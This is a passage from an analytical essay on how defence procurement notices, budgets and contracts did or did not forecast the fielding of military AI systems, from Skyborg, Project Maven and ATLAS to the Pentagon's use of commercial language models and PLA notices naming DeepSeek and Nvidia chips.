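Another part of the Air Force, its research laboratory, had issued a request for information (RFI) on 15 March 2019 about Skyborg, a cheap uncrewed combat aircraft that would carry that kind of AI. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative* gives the aim as an early operational prototype "fielded by the end of calendar year 2023". The laboratory wanted mature technology and, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Skyborg unmanned combat aircraft to push bounds of artificial intelligence (AI)*, was interested only in technology that could move quickly to operational use.

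The RFI was stronger evidence than most. The project had existed since October 2018 and had fiscal 2019 funding, and a test unit at Edwards Air Force Base in California had already agreed to fly small, fast drones for it. But the sponsor was a laboratory, with no squadron waiting for the aircraft and no production budget, so the RFI was a much more reliable guide to the direction of development than to the fielding date.

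The Air Force eventually bought this kind of aircraft under another name, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a drone meant to fight alongside crewed jets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the ACE dogfights were meant to help develop it. On 17 June 2026 the service announced the first production contracts, for General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). That was 87 months after the Skyborg request and two and a half years after a prototype was supposed to be in service. An analyst who had searched only for "Skyborg" would have missed the contracts.

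The aircraft were still in testing at the end of 2026. Anduril's Ohio plant finished its first one in late July (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). In mid-September the type had yet to take part in a large exercise (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). The General Atomics version launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay in a test reported on 2 December (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). If no operational unit has one yet, the lead time to fielding is already more than 92 months, compared with the 57 the laboratory planned. Doubling the planned interval would have put the first fielding in late 2028.

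The planned fleet size also changed. In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand collaborative combat aircraft within a decade. According to Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, the plan by September 2026 was for at least 500 by 2032, which was still higher than the figures the service had recently given.

In its 2019 request, the laboratory emphasised an open, modular design in which the autonomy was not tied to a particular aircraft. That detail proved much more accurate than the date. In 2026 the Air Force bought airframes from two companies and chose six companies, possibly including some of the same ones, to compete on the software that flies them (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). A reader in 2019 could have forecast that AI developers would be able to win a place on the aircraft without building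 one.

### What the early documents had in common

| Capability | First public document | Contract | Best evidence so far | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False online personas | June 2010, market survey | Probably by September 2010 | Covert accounts from 2017, linked to the US military in 2022 but not to this contract | 88 months |
| AI-flown fighter (ACE) | May 2019, industry day | Trial teams chosen October 2019 | AI controls an F-16 in flight, December 2022; a test | 43 months |
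| Uncrewed combat aircraft | March 2019, Skyborg RFI | Production contracts, June 2026 | Aircraft in production and still testing | Over 92 months |
| Short-range drone (Skydio) | April 2019, prototype selection | Production agreement, February 2022 | First deliveries, September 2022, to a training school | 41 months |

Each of the three documents studied here was backed by an organisation that had agreed to do something with the product, but the kinds of organisation differed, and so did the results. The persona notice listed places where staff would use the software, and the Air Force bought it within about three months. The Skyborg request and the ACE announcement had testers and instructor pilots attached to them, and tests came first. It seems reasonable to forecast a programme's next event from the kind of work its named partner does.

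Later funding, which the first document could not have shown, was useful mainly as confirmation. Eight months after the personas notice, a general asked senators to fund the wider campaign in full. For ACE, it was enough that DARPA was still paying for flights in 2024. An analyst who had formed a view from the first document should have checked each year whether the work was still funded.

Repeated requests helped most when they came from offices with separate budgets. The ACE announcement and the Skyborg request both described AI flying cheap aircraft beside crewed ones, and the connection was visible at the time because Jennings's article on ACE included a picture of the Skyborg concept. The two requests still weren't independent evidence, because both offices served the same air force and had probably heard the same briefings.

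Contracts for maintenance and other running costs should be stronger evidence than any of these, because an armed force seldom pays to maintain something it doesn't have. The persona notice, which asked for servers on annual terms, is a weak example. DiResta's account of the Pentagon's news sites is a clearer one. The sites go back to a Special Operations Command programme of about 2008. Congress nominally cut off the programme's money in 2014, but the sites carried on under new names. In 2026 the original contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, was paying for Google advertisements for all seven of the newest sites. DiResta cautions that this does not prove who controls the content. Even so, an analyst who kept following the contractor would have had a better idea of what the Pentagon was still doing than one who stopped when the budget line ended.

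### Why these cases cannot give a hit rate

The search for such cases began with outcomes, so the cases can't show that public documents predict well. For example, somebody saw AI fly an F-16 and then looked for the first announcement. A search like this leaves out the notices that led nowhere.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the US military published 400 comparable notices over the same years. The hit rate would be 75 per cent if 300 of them led to a fielded system, and 1 per cent if four did. An analyst who collected only the best stories could find the same four cases either way, so those cases alone can't show the hit rate.

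The known cases also depend on publicity. Reporters found the persona notice because hackers had published the files of a firm that had been interested in it, and the evidence of use exists because Twitter and Meta removed some accounts and shared the data. A similar purchase with no leak and no takedown would look like a request that came to nothing. Estimates based on known cases can therefore be too high or too low, because both failures and undetected successes are missing.

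Hindsight also biases lead times, because the analyst picks the starting document after the outcome is known. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft has several possible starting points. Its production contracts came 87 months after the Skyborg request and 85 months after the ACE announcement. Counting from the first notice with the aircraft's eventual name would give a shorter interval. In 2019 nobody could have known which of that year's notices would lead to anything. A fixed rule, such as always starting from the earliest notice for the named programme, would at least stop the analyst from choosing the most impressive interval.

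To measure a hit rate, a researcher has to choose the documents before looking at the outcomes. One way is to take every notice for a new software capability that one office posted in one year, then look for evidence that each capability was fielded within a set period, such as five years. The notices have to be of a similar kind. The contracting office at MacDill must have bought plenty of routine goods in 2010, and including those would push the rate close to 100 per cent without measuring how often capabilities like persona software are fielded.

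Even a careful study would give only a rough estimate. If 10 of 40 notices led to fielding, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 per cent. The study would also count secretly fielded capabilities as failures, so the researcher should report the result as a minimum.

A design that medical researchers use for rare diseases starts from outcomes and takes less work. They compare people who have the disease with people who don't, and count how many in each group had been exposed to some risk. Here the researcher would list fielded systems and abandoned projects, and count how many of each had an early public request. In an invented example, 24 of 30 fielded systems (80 per cent) and 15 of 30 abandoned projects (50 per cent) had one. A request is then 1.6 times as likely for a fielded system, so finding one would raise a 20 per cent forecast of fielding to 29 per cent. The method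 can't produce the starting 20 per cent, which has to come from a conversion rate measured some other way.

Fielded systems are much easier to list than abandoned projects. Armed forces announce fielded systems but tend to forget abandoned projects, so when outsiders know about an abandoned project, it is usually because of the request itself. Every project on a list compiled from those requests would have a public request, so comparing that list with the fielded systems would make requests look like a sign of failure. The researcher would need a source that doesn't depend on procurement notices, such as audits, officials' memoirs or a list of cancelled projects from the buying office.

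## Cases where procurement documents misled or said nothing

Testing whether a published request predicts a fielded system requires counting the cases where procurement documents misled forecasters or gave no warning, as well as the early warnings that came true. A **false alarm** is a request or target that the state doesn't meet. A **misreading** occurs when the document is accurate but readers take it as evidence of the wrong thing. A **miss** is a capability that a state builds or keeps without publishing a request that an outsider would have recognised.

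False alarms make requests more common among systems that never arrive, and misses make them less common among systems that do. Both reduce the ratio in the odds formula, so each request is weaker evidence that a system will arrive. A misreading does not change the ratio, but it leads the forecaster to apply it to the wrong forecast.

### False alarms

In July 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) invited technology companies to hear about its Extreme Vetting Initiative, and added a second day because so many wanted to attend. ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, not the armed forces, but it buys under the same federal rules. Its slides, Homeland Security Investigations' *Industry Day* (2017), describe a single contract to automate visa vetting, including "determinations via automation" about which data to act on. ICE also wanted to estimate an applicant's probability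 of becoming a "positively contributing member of society", according to The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's "Extreme Vetting" Program* (2017).

In May 2018 ICE dropped machine learning from its vetting plans. The agency said it could find no "out of the box" product that was good enough, according to *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019). That August ICE gave General Dynamics a $113 million contract for 180 analysts to screen social media.

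An analyst could easily mistake this false alarm for a success. ICE had told vendors it hoped to make an award in fiscal 2018, about a year after the event, and it did so 13 months later. Matching requests to awards would therefore show an AI request that became a nine-figure contract on time. Only the text of the contract shows that ICE was paying for people instead of AI.

There was public evidence in 2017 that the AI part would fail. In February the department's inspector general had reported on four pilots of social media screening. Sharma writes that each did poorly at finding damaging information, ranking leads or matching accounts to the right people. In its answers to vendors, published as The Intercept's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 19, 2017* (2017), ICE said that the contracts it wanted to replace were mostly for analysts, that funding was uncertain and that probably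 no single product would meet its needs. Given those answers, the event was a market survey, even though its slides sounded precise.

The most ambitious requirement came from the White House. ICE took the phrase about contributing members of society almost word for word from President Trump's first travel ban, signed that January. In November, 54 technology experts wrote that no computational method could reliably assess the traits ICE wanted to measure, according to Business Insider's *The Trump administration's extreme vetting plan is being blasted*. (Sharma counts 52 signatories.)

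That objection still holds in part. Today's models can read and sort social media posts far more accurately than those of 2017, but nobody has a reliable record of which past visitors turned out to be "positively contributing", so there is nothing to train a predictor on. If ICE repeated the request now, a forecaster should give automated searching a high probability and a working predictor of character a very low one, though the agency might still buy one that doesn't work.

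The Army's Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked vehicles and robots, had nearly every sign of commitment that can appear in a budget book, including its own budget lines, a lead contractor and billions of dollars. In 2003 the Army expected the first unit to be ready by the end of 2010. Defense Secretary Robert Gates moved to cancel the vehicles in April 2009, and the Pentagon ended the programme that June, after spending about $18 billion. The Army carried some sensors, a small robot and parts of the network into a follow-on effort, then dropped most of those too.

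For the Army's Future Combat Systems, audits were a better basis for forecasting than the budget. GAO told Congress in 2005 that the Army had invested $4.6 billion in the program, but that only one of its more than 50 critical technologies was mature. By then the Army had postponed the first unit from 2010 to 2014. The spending was good evidence of how much the Army wanted the system, but almost no evidence that its parts would work.

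Congress can also set a target without funding it. The defence policy act for fiscal 2001 set a goal that a third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet would be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces met neither goal. No service had budgeted money to buy such aircraft in quantity. The nearest candidate, a joint Air Force and Navy combat drone, was still experimental when the Pentagon cancelled it in 2006.

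The 2010 date was implausible from the start. GAO found that recent major programmes took an average of 132 months to reach their first users. At that pace, a programme that began when Congress passed the act in October 2000 would have reached its first users in late 2011, and its aircraft would have made up a third of the fleet much later. The US military did fly large numbers of drones by 2010, but mainly for surveillance and for strikes where the enemy had no air defences.

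Replicator was a partial false alarm. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said the Pentagon would field cheap autonomous systems in the "multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. Press reports put deliveries by August 2025 in the hundreds. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Defense Innovation Unit ran the effort until the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over.

Hicks had given a quantity and a deadline, so the target was easy to score, but outsiders had little information about progress before then. Replicator began without its own budget line, and the Pentagon kept some of the chosen systems and most of the quantities secret. In May 2024, with 15 months left to deliver nearly everything, the Pentagon named the first system, the Switchblade 600, an attack drone already in production.

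In 2023, a forecaster could have compared Replicator closely with the Skydio drone, which took 41 months to go from prototype selection by the same unit to first delivery. Replicator's drones were more mature, so some would probably arrive on time, but thousands would need factories that nobody had yet shown to exist. It made sense to estimate the probability that some would arrive on time separately from the probability that thousands would.

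Later accounts can misstate a programme's target. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* plausibly blames hardware reliability and supply bottlenecks for the delays. But it gives Replicator's goal as hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2028, apparently confusing it with the later Drone Dominance programme. Anyone scoring a target should save the original announcement.

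### Misreadings

In February 2019 the US Army asked companies for white papers on technology for its Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), to help ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could by hand. The news site Quartz reported the request on 26 February under the headline "The US Army Wants to Turn Tanks Into AI-Powered Killing Machines".

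The engineers described a more modest system in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019). ATLAS would compare data from several sensors, list "objects of interest" and turn the gun towards the one the crew picked. The gunner would then look through the sight and decide whether to shoot. The gun could not fire unless the gunner pressed a palm switch.

The misreading came largely from vocabulary. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) explains that the military uses "lethality" for anything that makes a weapon more effective, including a better infrared sensor. Officers also use "engagement" for a meeting with a tribal elder over tea. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, thought the phrase about engaging targets essentially matched the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy.

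Within hours after the notice appeared, the head of the Pentagon's AI centre warned the Army about a possible "firestorm". The Army then added a paragraph placing the work under directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and denying any change in that policy. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* reproduces the paragraph. The headline of Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) suggested that the programme itself was changing, but the Army had changed only the notice's wording.

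The new paragraph was also less reassuring than it sounded. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although Defense One wrote that it requires humans to have a veto over armed robots, with limited exceptions. Weapons outside the directive's standard categories need the approval of three senior officials, and a Pentagon spokeswoman said that none had yet needed that review. News of such a review would have been much better evidence of a tank that fires by itself than anything in the ATLAS notice.

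Readers in February 2019 could have corrected the headline about ATLAS by reading the article beneath it, in which the Army said it wanted to help soldiers, not replace them. The notice also compared ATLAS with a "manual process", which implied a crew. It was weak evidence that the Army would field even the aiming aid, because it only called for white papers and its sponsors were engineering centres with no tank unit attached.

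Russell also argued that, whatever the notice's wording, the Army could easily remove the approval step later, and that rivals would judge ATLAS by what it could become. He was right that this would take little engineering. Bruce Jette, then the Army's acquisition chief, later told Breaking Defense that an officer might one day clear a platoon of robots to fire on a whole group of targets. His remark is evidence that officials had thought about looser control, but not that they had asked for it. The notice justified raising the forecast for AI-aided gunnery slightly and the forecast for autonomous firing hardly at all.

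By October 2020, 20 months after the notice, ATLAS was still a joint effort of two engineering centres, but the Army had replaced "Automated" in its name with "Aided". The new name appears in the title of a video by Thompson (2020), *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*. An analyst searching for the full original name would have missed the later record.

The "Aurora" line in the Air Force's fiscal 1986 procurement list, published in early 1985, was much harder to interpret because it was only a name and some numbers. Accounts of the amounts differ, but the usual figures are about $80 million for 1986 and $2.3 billion for 1987. The line then disappeared from the budget books. Aviation writers came to believe that it had paid for a very fast spy plane to replace the SR-71, which the Air Force retired in 1990.

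Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, wrote in his 1994 memoir that Aurora was a code name for money for the B-2 bomber competition. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since Northrop had won that competition in 1981, and Rich had reasons to protect secrets. But bomber production would explain why Aurora's budget grew 28-fold in a year, and no Aurora spy plane has come to light in four decades.

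In 1985 the public knew that Northrop was building a stealth bomber and that the Air Force was hiding its cost, so several billion dollars of bomber money had to be somewhere in the budget. An analyst should have checked whether the unexplained budget line paid for that bomber before attributing it to an unknown programme.

### Misses

Total Information Awareness was a DARPA programme to find terrorists by looking for patterns in very large collections of records, such as travel and payment data. DARPA openly invited proposals in 2002. After an outcry over privacy, it renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress then ended its funding in the fiscal 2004 defence appropriations act, so an analyst following the public budget would have recorded the programme as cancelled.

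In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that parts of the work had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency, under new code names and with some of the same contractors. In the public law, Congress had exempted certain tools for "counterterrorism foreign intelligence" from the ban and described them in a classified annex. Anyone who read the whole provision in 2003 could have known that some of the work would continue in secret, though not which parts or where.

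A forecaster should have recorded the programme as "unresolved". Harris's report shows that development continued, but it is much weaker evidence that analysts came to rely on the tools, so counting the programme as fielded would also be a mistake.

**Project Maven** is the most important miss for anyone forecasting military AI, because its software reached users before it had its own budget line. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) was the best early document, a memorandum signed on 26 April 2017 by Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary. Work told the new team to "field technology" that would help analysts get through drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. He wanted monthly reports, and he wanted the software added to existing systems in 90-day sprints.

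Officials were open about the schedule. In July 2017 the Department of Defense announced that Maven would send algorithms to a war zone by the end of the year, starting with 38 classes of objects. According to press reports, the algorithms were first used that December, in the Middle East, eight months after the memorandum. By 1 May 2018 the team had delivered half a dozen capabilities, and commands in Africa and the Middle East had the software, the team's deputy chief said at a Defense Daily event.

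Solicitations gave little help in forecasting Project Maven. Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* reports that Maven held an industry day for more than 300 people on 24 October 2017, but that was only about two months before the first deployment. It isn't clear whether any public notice described the first contract.

Later contracts for Project Maven were hard to connect to it. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the Maven team solicited proposals through the Army Research Laboratory. Three of the four contracts signed between September 2018 and February 2020 went to ECS Federal, an IT contractor. Google had worked on Maven as a subcontractor, and the public learned of its role from journalists in March 2018, not from a contract notice.

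The budget record was just as confusing:

| Fiscal year | Where Maven's money was | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "General support" for the Pentagon's intelligence chief | $31 million requested, $131 million granted |
| 2019 | Program element 0305245D8Z | $93.1 million authorised |
| 2020 | Program element 0307588D8Z | $221.2 million requested |
| 2021 | Program element 0308588D8Z | $250.1 million requested |

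The 2018 figures come from *Omnibus hands $100M increase to Pentagon's artificial-intelligence 'pathfinder'* (Doubleday, 2018). Sludge's *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (2018) instead compares $16 million in the 2018 policy act with $93.1 million in the 2019 one, almost a sixfold rise. Gettinger (2018), in a study of drone spending, found an 81 per cent rise to more than $100 million in the 2019 request. Compared with the $131 million Congress had actually granted for 2018, $93.1 million was a 29 per cent cut. All these analysts had spotted Maven by the summer of 2018, but readers could not tell from their figures how fast it was growing.

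The Pentagon gave Maven its own program element in February 2019, more than a year after the first deployment, so the budget line lagged fielding. The budget exhibit, Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* (2019), shows zeros for earlier years but gives the number of the older program element that the work moved from.

A year later Maven again had a new number and a row of zeros in its cost table. Its video software was already running at 40 sites across four services, according to the Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Teams* (2020), but a reader who saw only the table would have thought the project had not yet begun.

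The planned spending for later years also deserved little trust. Between the two exhibits, the plans for fiscal 2023 and 2024 each rose by exactly $75 million, which suggests that budget staff added a round sum to the old plan without estimating what the work would cost. The plans showed spending falling after 2022, which Defense Daily reasonably presumed would happen as the services began fielding the technology themselves. Spending on the successor platform, the Maven Smart System, later grew instead. Toh and Ayoub report plans for nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original budget.

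Maven also generated few solicitations as it grew. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *Building the Tech Coalition* links the success of the Maven Smart System and similar projects to senior officials willing to champion them, flexible contracts, mature technology and direct access to operations. Forecasters probably miss software this way more often than ships or aircraft, because a small team can add software to equipment that units already have.

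The evidence that would have prevented the miss was public within days. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) published the memorandum that April. The memorandum had a senior sponsor, a named military campaign and a short timetable, which would be strong signs in a solicitation. An analyst who applied the same tests to memoranda and speeches could have forecast fielding within about a year.

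### Warning signs

- **A requirement copies a political order.** Look for evidence that somebody has tested whether it is possible.
- **The office now pays people to do the work.** The contract may turn out to be for more people, so read the award before counting it as AI.
- **The budget is large but auditors call the technology immature.** Give the audit more weight when forecasting the date.
- **A target has no list of products, no budget line or no factory behind it.** Forecast the first delivery and the full quantity separately.
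- **A headline depends on one military word.** Find out how the issuing office uses it, and save the notice before officials revise it.
- **A budget line has a name but no description.** Try to match it to known programmes whose costs are secret.
- **Congress ends a programme but leaves an exception.** Keep following the contractors and watch for new names.
- **A "new" budget line has only zeros behind it.** Search its text for an older number, and search memoranda and speeches for the project's name.

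## What changes when the state buys commercial AI models

The Pentagon commissioned Project Maven's first algorithms, but OpenAI built ChatGPT without a request from any defence ministry. When private labs sell the same model to armies, banks and students, a solicitation can't give early warning that the model will exist, though it might still show that an army will use it. To test this, an analyst has to measure the time from a model's release to the first military document about it, and from that document to military use.

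### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was already testing language models in simulated conflicts by July 2023. A month later the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out where its staff could safely use generative AI. It issued requests for information about generative AI in 2023 and 2024, and closed the task force in December 2024. Millions of people were already using language models, so these requests gave forecasters no warning that the technology was coming. At most, a forecaster could learn from them that officials were still looking for uses.

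Military use began without any well-known solicitation for a particular model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Drinkall writes that Claude became available on a cloud service for classified data in November 2024, through Amazon and the software company Palantir. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, again through partners' platforms.

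The Pentagon did not sign directly with the labs until mid-2025, when it reached agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each agreement was for prototypes worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. The military had begun using Anthropic's Claude at least six months before the agreement.

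The public could not read the agreements when they were signed in July 2025. The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. By the time they came out in September 2026, 14 months after the signings, tools based on the companies' prototypes were already running on classified networks. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That covers nearly anything an armed force does, so a reader with the full text in July 2025 would still have learned little about the first uses.

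In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Google's agreement came five months earlier, the clearest case in this sequence of a contract coming before use. The site had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by the end of August 2026.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) lists its seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil, which had already been open for a month. The memorandum was more useful for forecasting AI agents, which Hegseth wanted for battle management and office work. By July a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, according to a photo caption in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But an official told Vincent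 in September, "I can't build agents", so the feature had probably reached only some users.

### A fielded model that the Pentagon removed

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law hadn't kept pace with the surveillance AI made possible. The Pentagon held that it must be free to put its software to any lawful use, without a supplier's veto.

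Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026. Anthropic then asked Palantir about the operation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the question made leaders realise how much they depended on one supplier. On 24 February, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy or sabotage.

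The Pentagon had relied on two laws to blacklist Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under the other law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it.

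A complete win for Anthropic in court would not by itself put Claude back in use at the Pentagon. MeriTalk notes that the August ruling doesn't oblige the department to use it. The department had moved about two-thirds of the way off Anthropic's products by June, and on 10 September Michael put the figure at 90 per cent, with the rest to follow by the end of the month. There is still some chance of a return, since the California judge found that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

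When the state buys from several competing labs, a forecast about the function will stay accurate longer than one about the product. A forecaster who recorded Claude as fielded in January 2026 was right, but would probably have been wrong by October. One who recorded "a commercial language model inside Maven" would have been right on both dates, because the Pentagon replaced Claude there with other companies' models.

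Two public documents from January had pointed towards the dispute. Hegseth's memorandum, issued 49 days before the ban, required an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Although sellers' conditions rarely matter when a state buys trucks, analysts should read them when it buys a commercial model.

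The clause applies to both office chatbots and targeting software, so it is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted no restrictions but weak evidence that it planned to let a language model fire weapons.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia in Chinese notices

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it for free. By March a PLA unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models". McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, quote the range's list of functions, which included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

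That notice came 40 to 70 days after the model's release. The two analysts picked it as an example, so there may be an earlier one and the true gap may be shorter. In May a PLA laboratory wanted to use "DeepSeek-70B", probably a smaller version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on an open model from Meta. In August another unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison. Undated notices call for DeepSeek in software that controls groups of uncrewed vehicles and in "psychological attack" systems.

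All of these requests came after the model's release, but they may have come before military use. Nobody has published evidence that any of the systems reached a unit, and McFaul and Bresnick caution that their documents can't support comprehensive claims about adoption. The units were paying for the software and equipment around DeepSeek, which was itself free.

Requests for chips came years after the chips were announced. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced its A100 in May 2020, and the United States barred its sale to China in October 2022. In July 2024, 50 months after the announcement, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide A100s or an older Nvidia chip. The laboratory whose request named DeepSeek-70B wanted sixteen H100s, which Nvidia had announced 38 months earlier.

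A late request for a chip can mean unmet demand instead of new interest, because chips stay useful for years and buyers who can't easily get them keep asking. Those gaps therefore don't mean that Chinese officers were slow to notice the chips. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177, more than any other model. The A800, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 rules, appears in 70 from the roughly twelve months when it was legal.

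Chips are also inputs, and a request for them is useful to a forecaster mainly when the buyer states a purpose. The laboratory that sought H100s in May 2025 wanted them for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which suggests work on how equipment appears to radar and heat sensors. A Cyberspace Force unit specified in January 2024 that its servers must run hashcat, a password-cracking program. A request for a "high-performance server" with no stated purpose is of little use for forecasting.

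WireScreen's headline overstates its evidence. Its 177 records include civilian government buyers and failed tenders, so they do not represent 177 military deliveries. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counts at least 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, enough to fill seven standard eight-chip servers. The count is a minimum because buyers often hide the chips inside large mixed orders. WireScreen also found that a logistics force had bought 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) of computing by the hour. A count of chip orders would miss such a purchase because the military receives no chips.

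### Did the document lead or follow?

| Document | What already existed | Gap after release | Did it lead military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lima, August 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 months | Yes for wide use, though tests had begun |
| Agreement with Anthropic, July 2025 | Claude, March 2023 | 28 months | No; use began in 2024 |
| Agreement with Google, July 2025 | Gemini, December 2023 | 19 months | Yes, by 5 months for GenAI.mil |
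| AI strategy memorandum, January 2026 | GenAI.mil, December 2025 | 1 month | No for GenAI.mil; partly for agents |
| PLA cyber range notice, March 2025 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | About 2 months | Unknown |
| PLA request for H100 chips, May 2025 | H100, March 2022 | 38 months | Unknown |
| PLA request for A100 computing time, July 2024 | A100, May 2020 | 50 months | Unknown |

Every document appeared after the commercial product. Where a document came before military use by a measurable interval, it gave about five months' warning, compared with 41 months for the Skydio drone.

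### Budgets written before the models existed

Planning for fiscal 2027 probably began in early 2024, before DeepSeek R1, Claude Gov and GenAI.mil existed and about 18 months before the first direct agreements with the labs. A planner could have written a budget line for language models, but would probably have been thinking of a chatbot that answers questions. By the time the fiscal year began in October 2026, Hegseth had been asking for nine months for agents that carry out tasks.

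Budget planning can't keep up with commercial model releases, and the January memorandum makes this more obvious. In it, Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and to make this "a primary procurement criterion".

Security approval is also slower than the target. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. If a lab released a new model every four months and approval took six, each model would be out of date before anyone could use it. Hegseth also created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law, but Courtney points out that it deals with obstacles only after they arise.

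A budget line can still fund capacity, such as licences, computing and the staff who connect a model to military data. The $46 billion request for AI computing in 2027 is therefore useful for forecasting how much AI the Pentagon could run, but of little use for forecasting which AI it will run. The lab's release date plus the time that security approval takes is a better starting point for forecasting when a new kind of model will reach users.

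### Purchases that leave little trace

A military can get a commercial model through a contract that doesn't mention it. Drinkall's list of American projects marks the use of language models in the May 2024 Maven contract as "inferred", because the public record described a Palantir platform. Nearly two years later, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Maven already contained prompts and workflows built with Claude.

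A low price can also make a purchase easy to miss. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the US government for a nominal $1, so an analyst adding up contract values would have recorded almost nothing for the deal.

Open-weight models leave the least evidence. A PLA unit with its own servers could download DeepSeek without a tender, a supplier or a payment, so finding no notice from that unit is only weak evidence that it isn't using the model. As a hypothetical example, if a forecaster gives a unit a 50 per cent chance of using DeepSeek, and only one in ten users publishes a notice while non-users publish none, then finding no notice lowers the forecast only to 47 per cent.

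### What a notice still reveals

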